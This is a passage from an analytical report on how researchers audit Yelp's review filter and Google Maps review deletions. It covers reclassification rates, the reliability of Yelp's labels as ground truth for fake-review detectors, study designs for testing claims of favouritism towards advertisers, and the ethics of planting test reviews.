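Authors may have deleted the remaining reviews, or the crawler may have missed them after Yelp hid them. The auditor can calculate the reclassification rate twice, first excluding these reviews and then counting them all as reclassified. If the two results differ widely, the audit has not measured the rate precisely, however many reviews it covers.

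### Slips in the published figures

Some of the team's published figures are inconsistent with each other. The table below compares them with totals calculated from the team's more detailed counts.

| Figure | As published | Calculated from the detailed counts |
|---|---|---|
| CHI reviews with three or more changes | 157 | 166 |
| CHI reviews with two or more changes | 1,233 | 1,245 |
| Number of CHI crawls, in one caption | 5 | 8 |
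| Share of CHI reviews that changed class | 0.87% | 0.84% |
| Observations in all datasets | 12.5 million | 13.3 million |
| Unique reviews, in the title of the data announcement | over 2.5 million | 2.2 million |

The wrong total of 157 does not explain the figure of 1,233, because 1,079 plus 157 is 1,236. The caption in the longer version of the paper must also be wrong, because two reviews changed class five times, and observing five changes takes at least six crawls.

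The gap between 0.87% and 0.84% may come from which reviews were counted rather than from an error. A review that appears in only one crawl cannot change class, and leaving out about 42,000 such reviews would raise the rate to 0.87%. The team's EYG rate similarly used only reviews that appeared in both years. An auditor should state which reviews the percentage is based on.

The pattern counts also cover 627 fewer reviews than the stated CHI total. These are probably the ambiguous texts that the team dropped, since they make up only 0.045% of the dataset. The totals for observations differ, possibly because some businesses belong to more than one dataset. The text below the title of the data announcement gives the correct figure of 2.2 million unique reviews.

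None of these slips changes a main finding. The team published its analysis software, and Princeton CITP says that the pseudonymised data is enough to reproduce the paper's analyses, so other researchers can recalculate the totals.

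## What the changes on Yelp showed

All the findings on reclassification date from 2020 and 2021. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the crawls since, and the filter may behave differently now.

### Why so many hidden reviews came back

Of the EYG reviews that were initially hidden, 41.3% later became Recommended, while only 3.9% of the Recommended ones became hidden. Amos and colleagues conclude that Yelp tends to hide reviews at first and correct itself later.

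The two percentages exaggerate the imbalance, because nearly seven times as many reviews started out Recommended as hidden. If 2,249 reviews had moved in each direction, they would have made up 3.9% of the Recommended reviews but 26% of the hidden ones. The counts are better evidence. Yelp moved 3,566 reviews up and 2,249 down, a net gain of 1,317, or about 2% of the reviews compared. The counts were much closer in CHI, where 5,650 reviews ended higher than they started and 5,013 ended lower.

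The EYG reviews drifted towards Recommended, but that doesn't show that Yelp initially hid them. A review written in 2008 and hidden in 2012 may have spent three years on the main page. For a better test, an auditor could use the CHI data to take the reviews that customers posted between two crawls, note each one's class when it first appeared, and check whether a smaller share was hidden at the last crawl.

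The drift could also come from reviewers whose accounts matured. Someone who had written one review in 2012 may have written 30 by 2020. In CHI, Yelp hid a two-star review from October 2020 for four crawls and recommended it for the next four, after its author had posted three more reviews. In a case like this, Yelp may have initially lacked information rather than made a mistake. Yelp told Search Engine Roundtable that new information can make a reviewer "more trustworthy" and that its information about a review can grow stale. Stale information would explain some of the downward moves.

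Some accounts never mature because their owners give up. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, expected spammers to abandon an account once Yelp had hidden its reviews. Honest newcomers may do the same, and so never build up the history that might have led Yelp to release their reviews. So a review that stays hidden for eight years is not necessarily fake.

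Amos and colleagues also suggest that Yelp may have overhauled the filter between 2012 and 2020. Yelp is unlikely to have loosened it overall, because the median business had 12.2% of its reviews hidden in 2012 and 11.5% in 2020. The wave of changes that Search Engine Land reported in late 2018 took reviews out of Recommended, so it would have worked against the drift. But two crawls eight years apart cannot rule out that Yelp changed its reasons for hiding reviews while hiding about the same share.

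Deleted reviews could also have skewed the result, because the comparison covers only reviews that appear in both years. If Yelp deleted the worst of the hidden reviews, those that remained were better than average, and 41.3% is too high for the share that came back. Stony Brook University distributes a version of the 2012 data with 67,395 reviews, about 8,916 of them hidden. If Amos and colleagues used that version, only 473 reviews disappeared, 291 of them hidden. Even if all 291 had stayed hidden, the share would still have been 40%.

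It is not certain that they used it. They give the Recommended share in 2012 as 87.6%, compared with 86.8% in the Stony Brook data. A loss of 0.7% in eight years also seems very low for a site where reviewers delete reviews and Yelp closes accounts. Anyone with both datasets can settle this by counting.

Maturing accounts probably explain most of the drift, since they also fit the way reclassification varies with a review's age and author.

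### Newer reviews change class more often

Amos and colleagues grouped the EYG reviews by year of posting. Among those hidden in 2012, the newer ones were more likely to be Recommended in 2020. In CHI, the reviews that changed class repeatedly also tended to be newer. CHI probably understates this pattern, because a review posted halfway through the study appears in only half the crawls.

Yelp may become more confident about a review as it sees more activity from the reviewer. Amos and colleagues also suggest that early fake reviews were cruder, so Yelp misclassified fewer of them, or that the filter uses a review's age directly.

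The pattern could also arise without any of these. Suppose Yelp hides 100 honest and 100 fake reviews, then releases 30% of the remaining honest ones each year and none of the fakes. After one year, 70 of the 170 reviews still hidden are honest, and after six years, 12 of 112 are. An auditor who began crawling in the sixth year would see few reviews come back, even though Yelp released honest reviews at the same rate regardless of their age.

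Some reviews written in 2005 changed class during the CHI crawls, about 15 years later, so an auditor cannot assume that a review's class becomes final after some waiting period.

### An author's reviews usually share a class

In 1,175 cases in CHI, an author with several reviews had one reclassified. In 924 of them (79%), all of the author's reviews were in the same class afterwards. Amos and colleagues also checked how often two reviews by the same author were in the same class. Relative to chance, the results differed greatly between the two classes.

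| Class of the review | Agreement expected by chance | Agreement found |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 89% | 95.1% |
| Not Recommended | 11% | 94.7% |

Nearly nine in ten CHI reviews are Recommended, so even if Yelp ignored authors, two reviews by the same author would usually both be Recommended, and it would be unusual for both to be hidden. The 94.7% is therefore much stronger evidence that Yelp judges authors as well as individual reviews.

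An author's reviews can all be in the same class without having moved there together. If an author has six Recommended reviews and one hidden one, and Yelp releases the hidden one, all seven are then Recommended although only one moved. A better measure would be the share of an author's reviews that changed class between the same two crawls. Amos and colleagues did find one clear case of reviews moving together, in which Yelp hid an author's 18 reviews for a time and then restored them.

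The sample includes only authors with at least one reclassified review, because Yelp uses separate author identifiers for Recommended and hidden reviews. An author with five Recommended and two hidden reviews that never moved appears as two people, one with only Recommended reviews and one with only hidden ones. Such authors are the best evidence against the idea that Yelp judges people rather than reviews, but the analysis leaves them out. The 2012 data has one identifier per author, so a researcher could use it to count them.

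Even in this sample, 251 of the 1,175 authors still had reviews in both classes after the change. Either Yelp also judges reviews individually, or it takes time to apply a new decision to everything an author has written.

Amos and colleagues regard it as an error when the filter changes a review's class and later changes it back. That is right if the class is supposed to show whether a review is honest, because the 18 reviews did not become dishonest and then honest again. In that case, Yelp either hid useful reviews for a while or is now recommending 18 bad ones. But if the class partly reflects how much Yelp knows about an author, both changes can be correct.

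### Ratings that change without new reviews

Besides the business that rose from 3.5 to 4.5 stars, Amos and colleagues found one that fell from 2.5 stars to 1. Unless the 1 is rounded, all of that business's remaining Recommended reviews must have given it one star. For example, three five-star and five one-star reviews average 2.5, and if Yelp hides the three five-star reviews, the average falls to 1.

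These swings matter to owners. *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista, 2026) cites a Harvard Business School study in which an extra star on Yelp raised a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. For a restaurant that takes in $1 million a year, that is $50,000 to $90,000 more.

Large swings probably happen only at businesses with few reviews. To raise an average from 3.5 to 4.5 just by hiding reviews, Yelp has to hide at least 29% of the Recommended ones, even if every hidden review gave one star. The average CHI business has about 240 reviews, so Yelp would have to hide around 60 of them. At a business with seven Recommended reviews, hiding two one-star reviews would be enough.

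Amos and colleagues do not report how many businesses had large changes in their average rating, so the two examples may be extreme. A new audit should publish the share of businesses whose average moved by at least half a star, broken down by number of reviews.

The share of reviews that Yelp hides varies less among businesses with many reviews. Chance alone would produce this pattern, so it does not show that Yelp uses a quota. If every review had a 12% chance of being hidden, 28% of businesses with ten reviews would have none hidden. Among businesses with 1,000 reviews, nearly all would have between 10% and 14% hidden.

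In 2020, businesses with more reviews tended to have a smaller share of them hidden (a rank correlation of −0.31), and chance does not explain this pattern. Amos and colleagues suggest that these businesses are more established. Popular places may also attract more experienced reviewers, whom Yelp trusts more.

### Yelp's classes as ground truth

Stony Brook University distributes three of the datasets that researchers use to train and test fake-review detectors on Yelp's classes:

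| Dataset | Coverage | Businesses | Reviews | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | Chicago hotels and restaurants | 201 | 67,395 | 38,063 |
| YelpNYC | New York City restaurants | 923 | 359,052 | 160,225 |
| YelpZip | Restaurants in New York and nearby states | 5,044 | 608,598 | 260,277 |

YelpChi comes from the 2012 crawl. Stony Brook University calls its fake and genuine labels "near" ground truth because the filter is not perfect. The university also labels anyone with at least one hidden review a spammer, about a fifth of the reviewers in YelpChi.

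Researchers still use these labels. Kostin and colleagues trained a detector partly on them in 2026. When the detector gives a low-confidence result for a review, it retrieves similar ones from 768,683 that Yelp's filter had labelled and passes them to a language model, which makes the final decision. The paper describes some of these similar reviews as "verified genuine reviews", although Yelp had only recommended them. The limitations it lists do not include the reliability of the labels.

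YelpChi is also a standard test for software that detects fraud in networks of linked accounts or reviews. Zuo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let Relations Speak*, use it to train a language model that answers "fraud" or "normal". *GCTAM* (2026) and *Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection* (2026) also use it and explain that the labels come from Yelp's filter. *Detect by Yourself* (2026) describes the two classes as fraudulent or spam reviews and benign ones, and *Beyond Sparse Supervision* (2026) calls the labels public spam labels. From descriptions like these, a reader could easily think that someone had established which reviews were fake. *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (2025) uses Yelp's classes in the same way on about 359,000 reviews.

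The EYG counts indicate how far such labels can be trusted. If the 2012 classes are treated as the correct answers and the 2020 classes as a detector's guesses, the detector finds 59% of the "fakes", and 69% of the reviews it flags are "fake". Its accuracy would be about 77% on a test with equal numbers from each class. Mukherjee and colleagues reached 86% on such a test with restaurant reviews from the 2012 crawl, so their classifier reproduced Yelp's 2012 decisions better than Yelp's own filter did eight years later. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they trained on the 2012 classes and Yelp had eight more years of information. But it shows that a high score on YelpChi may partly measure how well a detector reproduces an old filter's decisions.

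The changes also give a minimum error rate for the labels. If the classes stand for fake and genuine, each of the 5,815 reviews that changed class had the wrong label in one of the two years, so at least 4.3% of the labels were wrong in at least one year. The true figure could be much higher, because a label that never changes can also be wrong. Over eleven months, fewer than 1% of CHI reviews changed class, so reclassification adds few errors to a newly collected dataset. Yelp's hiding of honest reviews is a larger problem.

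Mukherjee and colleagues make the fullest case for trusting Yelp's labels, though they admit that they have no hard proof. They trained a classifier on the words in restaurant reviews, and it distinguished hidden reviews from the others with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding data on reviewers' behaviour raised this to 86%. Three-quarters of the people who wrote hidden reviews had posted six or more reviews in one day, while 90% of other reviewers had never posted more than three in a day. They also argue that Yelp would not have kept an ineffective filter for seven years.

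Reviewers' behaviour is partly circular evidence that the hidden reviews are fake. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that Yelp probably uses this behaviour to decide what to hide. If Yelp hides reviews by people who post six in a day, the hidden reviews will come from such people whether or not the reviews are fake. Posting that often is suspicious, but it doesn't show what share of the hidden reviews are fake. Yelp's decision to keep the filter shows only that the company found it useful.

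A better defence is that the alternatives have serious problems too. An earlier team paid people $1 each to write fake hotel reviews, so it knew they were fake. Classifiers trained on these reviews were almost 90% accurate on others of the same kind, but only 53% to 55% accurate at telling Yelp's hidden reviews from its published ones. Mukherjee and colleagues take this to mean that people paid to write fakes for a study do not write like real spammers. Their comparison of word use supports that, but the score would also be low if many of Yelp's hidden reviews were honest. Asking people to pick out the fakes does not work either, because in the earlier study they did no better than guessing.

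Yelp's classes are easier to defend in studies that compare averages. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used hidden restaurant reviews as a stand-in for fraud and found that chain restaurants were less likely to have fake reviews. This comparison can hold despite many wrong labels if the filter makes mistakes at the same rate for chains and independents. It would be misleading if independents simply attracted more first-time reviewers.

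Amos, Maio and Mittal released their data partly so that others could check research based on Yelp's labels. Researchers could, for example, retest a detector on the 5,059 reviews that Yelp hid in both 2012 and 2020 and the 56,048 that it recommended in both years. These labels are more stable, though some of the hidden reviews may still come from honest people who never returned to Yelp.

Researchers should also avoid splitting an author's reviews between the training and test data. The network version of YelpChi links reviews by the same user, and Yelp tends to put them in the same class. A detector trained on the label of one review can often predict the labels of the others without learning anything about fake reviews.

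## Testing what drives the filter's decisions

Yelp tends to put all of an author's reviews in the same class, but the crawls alone do not show which facts about the author matter. Researchers have tried to identify them by predicting a review's class from what visitors can see, checking what happened before a review changed class, and comparing groups of places or reviewers. Planting test reviews would give stronger evidence but is hard to justify.

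### Predicting a review's class

Mukherjee and colleagues used about 64,000 reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in Chicago. Yelp was hiding 14% of the reviews. Their best restaurant classifier, with 86% accuracy, combined the words in a review with five facts about its author: the most reviews they had posted in one day, the share of their reviews that were positive, their average review length, how far their ratings differed from other people's, and how much they repeated themselves.

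That 86% comes from a test with equal numbers of hidden and Recommended reviews. In the real mix of restaurant reviews, 86% are Recommended, so a program that labelled every review Recommended would be right just as often. If the classifier kept the same error rate for each class on that mix, it would be right about 85% of the time, and just under half of the reviews it flagged would be ones Yelp had hidden. It would still be more useful, because it would find 87% of the hidden reviews and the other program would find none. Researchers should therefore report accuracy for each class separately.

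Mukherjee and colleagues did test a classifier on the real mix of hidden and published reviews, apparently using text alone. It scored about 32 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of hidden reviews found with the share of flags that were correct. Flagging every review would have scored 25.

Kamerer (2014), in *Understanding the Yelp review filter*, compared visible and hidden reviews of restaurants and religious organisations. The reviews themselves differed little, but Yelp was much more likely to hide those by people who wrote occasionally and had few connections on the site. According to Di Vito (2014), in *Researching Yelp*, Kamerer looked for trigger words and found none. The only difference in the text was that visible reviews were slightly longer.

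Yao, Angelov and colleagues (2018), in *Yelp's Review Filtering Algorithm*, fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of one of two outcomes, to a sample of restaurant reviews. The model was 78% accurate at predicting whether a review was Recommended. That would be a good result if half the sample was Recommended, but a poor one if the sample resembled the CHI dataset, where always predicting "Recommended" would be 89% accurate.

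Yao and colleagues found that Yelp was most likely to recommend positive reviews with substantive detail in a few moderately complex sentences. How often reviewers used the site also mattered. The result for text seems to conflict with Kamerer's finding that the text is unrelated to filtering, but experienced reviewers may write more detailed reviews. The text could then predict Yelp's decisions even if the filter relies on information about the author instead.

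A model can predict the filter's decisions without using the signals the filter uses. Suppose Yelp hides reviews from accounts less than a month old. Most new accounts have written only one or two reviews, so a model that uses only review counts will predict Yelp's decisions well. To tell the two rules apart, an auditor needs reviews for which they predict different outcomes, such as those by people who joined years ago and have written only one review.

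Mukherjee and colleagues' own results show how much such features overlap. When they removed the five facts about the reviewer one at a time, the restaurant classifier's accuracy never fell by more than 4.3 percentage points. Yelp also has information that outsiders lack, and the researchers suggest it might use IP addresses, session logs and even mouse movements.

The filter can also affect the features that seem to predict its decisions. A hidden review attracts fewer votes and friend requests, and its author may stop writing. Mukherjee and colleagues left out friend and review counts for this reason. Repeated crawls partly solve the problem, because an auditor can record an author's counts at one crawl and use them to predict which reviews the filter hides or restores by the next.

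Accuracy is a useless measure of how well a model predicts which reviews will change class. Only about 0.14% of CHI reviews changed class between two crawls, so a model that never predicted a change would be right about 99.86% of the time. A better test takes the 1% of reviews that the model ranks as most likely to change and measures what share of the actual changes they include. A random 1% of reviews would include about 1% of the changes.

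### What happened before a review changed class

Amos and colleagues looked at whether the author's numbers of reviews, friends and photos had changed before a reclassification. They describe four reviews from CHI:

| Posted | Stars | Author's friends and reviews | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 1 | 0 friends, 3 reviews | Hidden from the fifth crawl, with no account change |
| April 2017 | 4 | 3 friends, 22 reviews | Hidden from the fifth crawl, with no account change |
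| October 2020 | 2 | about 400 friends, 1 review at first | Recommended from the fifth crawl, after the author posted 3 more reviews |
| July 2013 | 5 | about 180 friends, 9 reviews at first | Recommended from the sixth crawl; the author had posted 2 reviews between the second and third |

The first two rows show that Yelp can reclassify a review without any change in those three counts. It may have updated the software or learned something about the account that visitors cannot see. The October 2020 review shows that 400 friends are not always enough to get a review recommended.

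The other two authors' new reviews may have had nothing to do with the change of class. Active reviewers post often, so many will have posted shortly before any given date. Coincidence is even more plausible for the review in the last row, which Yelp released about three to six months after the new posts. The gaps between CHI's crawls prevent a narrower estimate. If an auditor accepts any activity in the previous six months as an explanation, nearly every change at an active account will seem to have one.

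A proper test needs a comparison group. The auditor could compare 1,000 hidden reviews whose authors posted again between the second and third crawls with 1,000 whose authors did not. The groups should be similar in review age, rating and the authors' earlier counts, with only one review per author. At CHI's average rate, Yelp would release about six reviews per thousand between one crawl and the next. If it released 30 from the active group and six from the other between the third and fourth crawls, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

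The comparison also accounts for changes to the filter that affect both groups, such as a software update. Amos and colleagues found no crawl with significantly more reclassifications than the others. Three of the four reviews in the table changed class between the fourth and fifth crawls, but this is weak evidence of an update because Amos and colleagues picked these examples.

The result would be more convincing if the auditor also compared the groups' release rates before the new posts, because a difference at that stage would mean that the groups were never alike. The auditor should also count only releases that came after the crawl that first recorded the new posts, since some authors may have posted again because they noticed that Yelp had restored their review.

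Even then, the test would show only that activity matters. People who post again also log in, upload photos and read other reviews, and Yelp could be responding to any of these.

### Richer, poorer, denser and emptier places

In the national UDIS dataset, the median business in the least dense fifth of areas had 80% of its reviews Recommended, compared with 86% in the densest fifth. The range across income fifths was wider, from 78% in the middle fifth to 87% in the richest.

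Yelp also reclassified reviews more often in less dense and poorer areas, with one exception to each pattern. Reviews in the second-densest fifth of areas changed class significantly more often than the trend suggests. Amos and colleagues report that reviews in the second-richest fifth changed class less often than in the neighbouring fifths, but about as often as in the richest fifth, which is one of those neighbours. They presumably mean that the rate was lower than in the middle fifth.

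The error bars in their chart show 95% confidence intervals, with no mention of any adjustment for clustering. An average UDS stratum has about 72,000 reviews, of which only about 390 changed class. If the reviews were independent, the interval around the stratum's rate would be plus or minus about 10% of that rate. With the design effect of 3.5 assumed earlier for UDS, it would be about 19%. The rates of two average strata would then have to differ by roughly a quarter, instead of a seventh, for the difference to be significant.

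A few unusual neighbourhoods may also explain the odd strata. A handful of large ZIP codes can fill a stratum, so a burst of reclassifications in one of them could raise the whole stratum's rate. Anyone with the data can check this by recalculating the rate with each ZIP code left out in turn. If leaving out one ZIP code returns the second-densest fifth to the trend, that ZIP code explains the anomaly.

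Even a real difference in how often reviews change class in rich and poor areas would not show that Yelp treats poor areas differently. At the median business in the richest fifth, the oldest review was 3,425 days old, compared with 2,638 days in the poorest fifth. Newer reviews change class more often, so if reviews in poor areas are generally newer, they would change more often even with a filter that ignored location. A fairer comparison would use reviews of the same age, by authors with similar numbers of reviews.

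Amos and colleagues also compared businesses by their mask rules during the pandemic. Counting all reviews, 837 businesses that required masks averaged 3.89 stars, and 174 that didn't require them averaged 4.00. Without the hidden reviews, the averages were 3.92 and 3.90. The researchers suggest that the filter may mildly protect restaurants that require masks.

Most of the narrowing, however, came from businesses that did not require masks. Hiding reviews lowered their average by 0.10 stars, mainly by removing praise, and raised the average of businesses that required masks by only 0.03. Neither gap was statistically significant, and with only 174 businesses in the smaller group, the shift could easily be chance.

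### Newcomers and established reviewers

Singhal and Pacheco tested whether Yelp's filter disadvantages people with few friends and few reviews. They took 707,658 Recommended reviews from Yelp's open dataset and crawled the hidden reviews of 15,000 randomly chosen businesses. They found 178,747 hidden reviews across 13,239 of those businesses and none for the rest. They waited five to ten seconds between requests, and Yelp never blocked that crawl.

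The typical authors of the two classes were very different:

| | Recommended | Not Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of friends | 21 | 0 |
| Median number of reviews | 24 | 2 |
| Mean number of friends | 158 | 24 |
| Mean number of reviews | 122 | 8 |

They then fitted a logistic regression that also accounted for each review's length, spelling mistakes, sentiment and estimated likelihood of being fake. Each additional review by the reviewer raised the odds of a Recommended label by about 5%, and each additional friend raised them by 0.3%.

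Additional reviews mattered most for authors who had written few. Among the quarter of reviews whose authors had written least, one more review nearly doubled the odds. It raised them by 16% in the next quarter and 1.6% in the third, and made no measurable difference in the top quarter. One would expect this pattern if Yelp mainly needs enough activity to judge an unfamiliar reviewer.

The friends result is much less reliable. The smallest number of friends was one in the Recommended half and zero in the hidden half. It is hard to believe that all 707,658 Recommended reviews came from people with friends on Yelp, so the two sources probably record "no friends" differently. For instance, the software may have counted a placeholder such as "None" as one friend.

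The regression on authors with the fewest friends has the same problem. It estimates that one additional friend multiplies the odds of a Recommended label by a number with 258 digits. Estimates like this arise when a variable separates the two classes almost perfectly, which could easily happen if the classes were recorded differently. In the next quarter of authors, additional friends lowered the odds by more than a third. To avoid such results, an auditor should collect both classes in the same crawl with the same software.

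Singhal and Pacheco's control for fake reviews is also weak. They trained a detector on a separate set of labelled reviews, where it was 93% accurate, and it classified almost all the Yelp reviews as genuine. They take this as a sign that Yelp catches fakes well. But detectors often fail on reviews from a different source. Mukherjee and colleagues found that classifiers trained on fake reviews written for pay did little better than guessing on Yelp.

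The study supports the claim that newcomers' reviews are more likely to be hidden. That isn't necessarily unfair, because there may be good reason to hide a new reviewer's reviews until more is known about them. Singhal and Pacheco warn that correlation does not imply causation, and that some reviews may have changed class since they were collected.

They also audited Yelp's search ranking, which is separate from the filter. They recorded the order of restaurants in nine cities twice a day for 15 days in March 2023 and gave each restaurant an exposure score that falls from 1 at the top of the list. Restaurants in clusters of six or more scored 0.023 higher on average, after allowing for ratings, review counts and amenities. Around tenth place, this difference equals about two positions.

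In Chicago these clusters were mostly in wealthier and better-educated neighbourhoods, but in San Jose there was no such link. Four other cities fully or partly matched Chicago, and three did not. The model explained only about 8% of the variation in exposure, so a restaurant's position depends mostly on factors outside the model.

### Whether Yelp favours advertisers

Many business owners believe that Yelp hides good reviews, or restores bad ones, when they refuse to buy advertising. According to Di Vito, businesses had filed 684 complaints about Yelp with the Federal Trade Commission by 2014. Kamerer analysed them and found that almost a third accused the company of extortion. Yelp denied this on its website, saying that no one could pay to change reviews or ratings.

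The comments below BU Today's *Yelp Reviews*, a 2013 interview with the marketing professor Georgios Zervas, include several stories from business owners about Yelp's filter. A restaurant owner wrote that Yelp started filtering every good review after the owner stopped paying for advertising. But another owner, who was paying $300 a month, also complained of losing nearly all their reviews.

Many of these stories would arise by coincidence. The average CHI business had about 2.3 changes of class in eleven months. If Yelp's sales staff called 1,000 such businesses and all refused, almost 190 would have at least one review change class in the following month, assuming changes were spread evenly. The real number would be lower because changes are concentrated at some businesses, but owners who notice a change after a sales call are the ones most likely to complain.

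The filter's treatment of new accounts can also make it look as if Yelp is punishing a business. McGee's *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts* reports that a study by Luca and Zervas found Yelp hides extreme ratings and reviews by new accounts more often. If a salon's happiest customers join Yelp to give it five stars, the filter may hide most of their reviews and keep a regular user's complaint, whether or not Yelp has called the owner about advertising.

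A simple comparison of advertisers with other businesses could mislead in either direction. Luca and Zervas found that restaurants trying to offset bad reviews were among the worst offenders for fake reviews. If these restaurants also buy more advertising, advertisers will have more hidden reviews than other businesses even if the filter ignores advertising. Zervas said in the interview that he didn't know how Yelp's algorithm worked, but he thought it did a decent job.

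The 2018 wave of review losses, nicknamed "Ghost", is weak evidence against favouritism towards advertisers. Search Engine Land reported that advertising "didn't seem to matter" to which of its 696 monitored businesses lost reviews, but it didn't report how many of them advertised. If 200 did, and advertisers and non-advertisers both lost reviews at the overall rate of 27%, the true difference between their rates could still be as large as seven percentage points. Most of the affected businesses kept their rating, but 45 lost half a star and two lost a full star.

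The best evidence would come from following businesses as they start and stop advertising, which Kamerer told Di Vito he wanted to do. An auditor could run the test as follows:

1. Recruit businesses that will share the dates of their advertising contracts and of sales calls from Yelp.
2. Match each one with a similar business whose advertising did not change in the same period.
3. Follow only the reviews that existed before the contract or call, because advertising brings in new customers, and new customers may write reviews that the filter is likely to hide.
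4. Compare how many five-star and one-star reviews moved in each direction, before and after the date.

The star ratings matter because hiding two good reviews and hiding two bad ones would look the same in a simple count of changes.

At CHI's rates, Yelp would hide about 290 previously Recommended reviews in three months at 1,000 businesses of average size. If refusing to advertise doubled that number, the audit would almost certainly detect the effect, even after allowing for clustering, but it would probably miss an increase of a fifth. A null result would therefore rule out the blatant scheme that many owners describe but not a small advantage for advertisers.

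Yelp could make the test stronger by choosing at random which businesses its sales staff call. The businesses called and those not called would then differ only by chance, and an outsider could crawl both groups without matching them. For now, the accusation rests on anecdotes that coincidence can explain, and nobody has published a test strong enough to rule it out.

### Planting test reviews

By planting reviews, an auditor could vary one factor while holding the rest constant. For example, the auditor could open pairs of accounts identical except for a profile photo, post similar reviews from both, and see which ones Yelp hides. If Yelp hid 50% of the reviews without a photo and 30% of those with one, the auditor would need about 93 reviews of each kind to detect the difference reliably. Assigning the photos at random would show that the photo itself caused the difference, which no study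 of existing reviews can do.

Even this would reveal only part of the rule, because the accounts would all be new and the result might not apply to someone with 50 reviews. If the auditor opened all the accounts from one computer, Yelp might hide every review for that reason alone. To prevent this, the auditor would have to make the accounts look as if they belonged to unrelated people, much as a seller of fake reviews does.

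The main objection is harm to other people, because any planted review that gets past the filter misleads readers and changes a business's rating. If a café has ten Recommended reviews averaging four stars, one planted one-star review lowers the average to 3.7. The auditor can delete the review afterwards but cannot bring back customers who went elsewhere in the meantime. Singhal and Pacheco ruled out creating accounts or reviews on ethical grounds, and Amos and colleagues mention the method only as a possibility that would need care.

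A fake review posted with the business's permission would still deceive readers, and the permission could create a legal problem. Zervas told BU Today that the Federal Trade Commission considers a review deceptive advertising if it conceals a material connection between the reviewer and the business. Posting a false negative review without permission could lead to a defamation claim.

The auditor would also have to accept Yelp's terms to open the accounts, which would strengthen a contract claim. If Yelp discovered the accounts and banned the team, the audit's regular crawls could end too.

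Publishing a detailed account of which features get a review past the filter would also help people who sell fake reviews. *Researchers find that online reviews are compromised with transparent filter policies* (2024), a summary of a natural experiment on moderation, raises a similar concern about openness.

An experiment with honest reviews avoids most of these objections. The auditor could recruit 400 real customers whose reviews Yelp has hidden and ask a randomly chosen half to write about three other places they have visited. Nobody would post anything false, and the participants would choose the places and ratings themselves. If Yelp then released 20% of the original reviews in the group that wrote more and 10% in the other, 400 people would usually be enough to detect the difference.

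Yelp might still object, since it discourages businesses from asking for reviews and may not want researchers to ask either. The auditor should therefore ask Yelp first and tell participants to mention the study in their new reviews. Mentioning it could affect how the filter treats those reviews, but the auditor is measuring how it classifies the old ones. The experiment would directly test whether writing more reviews gets a hidden one released, which the October 2020 example only suggests.

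## Auditing platforms that delete reviews instead of hiding them

If a review is missing from Yelp's Recommended reviews, an auditor can look for it on the Not Recommended page. Google, Amazon and Trustpilot take filtered reviews down, so an outsider's only evidence is a copy from an earlier crawl. If the platform blocks a review before publication or removes it before the first crawl, the auditor never learns that it existed.

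Google does much of its filtering at that early stage. Google's *About missing or delayed reviews* explains that Google checks reviews against its policies, which can delay them by a few days. Since July 2026, it has emailed reviewers when it decides not to publish their reviews, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Review Not Posted Email Notice* (2026). A crawler can't detect these rejections because the reviews never appear on the page.

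### Following 9,048 Google Maps profiles for two weeks

The largest recent audit of deletions is *Gone in 7 days*, published on 16 October 2026 by Reviewflowz, which sells review-management software, and Cartelis, a data consultancy in Paris. Rijo (2026) describes the audit's method in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*. The team collected every review on 9,048 profiles each morning from 11 to 24 August 2026. It counted a review as deleted when it appeared in one complete listing but not in the next complete one. It discarded any crawl that had not reached the end of a listing, so that reviews missing because a page failed to load would not be counted as deletions.

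Reviewflowz has a commercial interest in the results. It sells alerts for deleted reviews and software that spaces out review requests, and both are easier to sell to owners who worry about losing reviews. The team took sensible precautions, such as choosing businesses at random from an open map dataset instead of using Reviewflowz's clients, and also reported several factors that made no difference.

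The sample has about 238 profiles for each combination of region, industry and group size. About half the profiles are in the United States and half in 40 European countries, excluding the United Kingdom. Equal groups make comparisons easier but do not match the mix of businesses on Google Maps. That matters because 3.9% of new positive reviews for home services disappeared in their first week, compared with 0.75% for hotels. The team also required at least 100 reviews at the first location it checked for each brand, which excluded many of the small businesses that losing a single review would affect most.

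Press reports give several totals for the study, which count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 4,876,933 | All reviews followed |
| 4.59 million | Reviews left after excluding six brands and three profiles |
| 2.7 million | Reviews in the comparison of those that name staff with those that don't |
| 25,895 | New reviews, posted from 7 to 17 August |
| 4,590 | Deletions among all reviews followed |
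| 3,022 | Deletions left after the exclusions |

The "nearly 5 million" in *Review Removals, SMB Misalignment, AEO a Mistake?, Local Product Inventory, ChatGPT Search* (Sterling, 2026) is the first of these. The 2.7 million is probably the part of the sample the team could use to compare staff names, because reviews without text contain no names, and there is nothing to compare within a business that lost no reviews.

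About 500 of the new reviews, or 1.95%, disappeared within seven days. One-star reviews had the highest rate. According to Axel's *Why Google deletes your reviews, and what you can do about it*, Reviewflowz's own account of the study, 5.7% of them disappeared within a week, compared with 1.8% of five-star reviews. A person's first review was 5.6 times as likely to disappear as one by an experienced contributor. Singhal and Pacheco found a similar disadvantage for newcomers on Yelp.

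The six excluded brands were four American pest-control chains and two Spanish gyms, which together had about a third of all deletions. Leaving them out lowers the two-week deletion rate from 0.094% of all reviews to 0.066%. The lower figure is a better guide for a typical business, but Google also does mass removals, so an audit should publish both figures. Sterling reports that even after the exclusions, 1% of businesses accounted for half of the removals.

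Extrapolating from two weeks in August, Axel also estimates that Google removes 1.4% of existing reviews a year. A single large purge at another time of year could make that estimate far too low.

The study also found that five-star reviews disappeared less often when the owner replied quickly. Of those with a reply by the second day, 1.5% disappeared between the third and seventh days, compared with 2.4% of the others. The team was right to count only replies made by the second day. Reviews that stay up longer have more time to receive a reply, so counting later replies would have made replying seem protective even if it did nothing. But owners who reply within two days may differ from other owners in many ways, so the result does not show that replying keeps a review from disappearing.

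### Working out who took a review down

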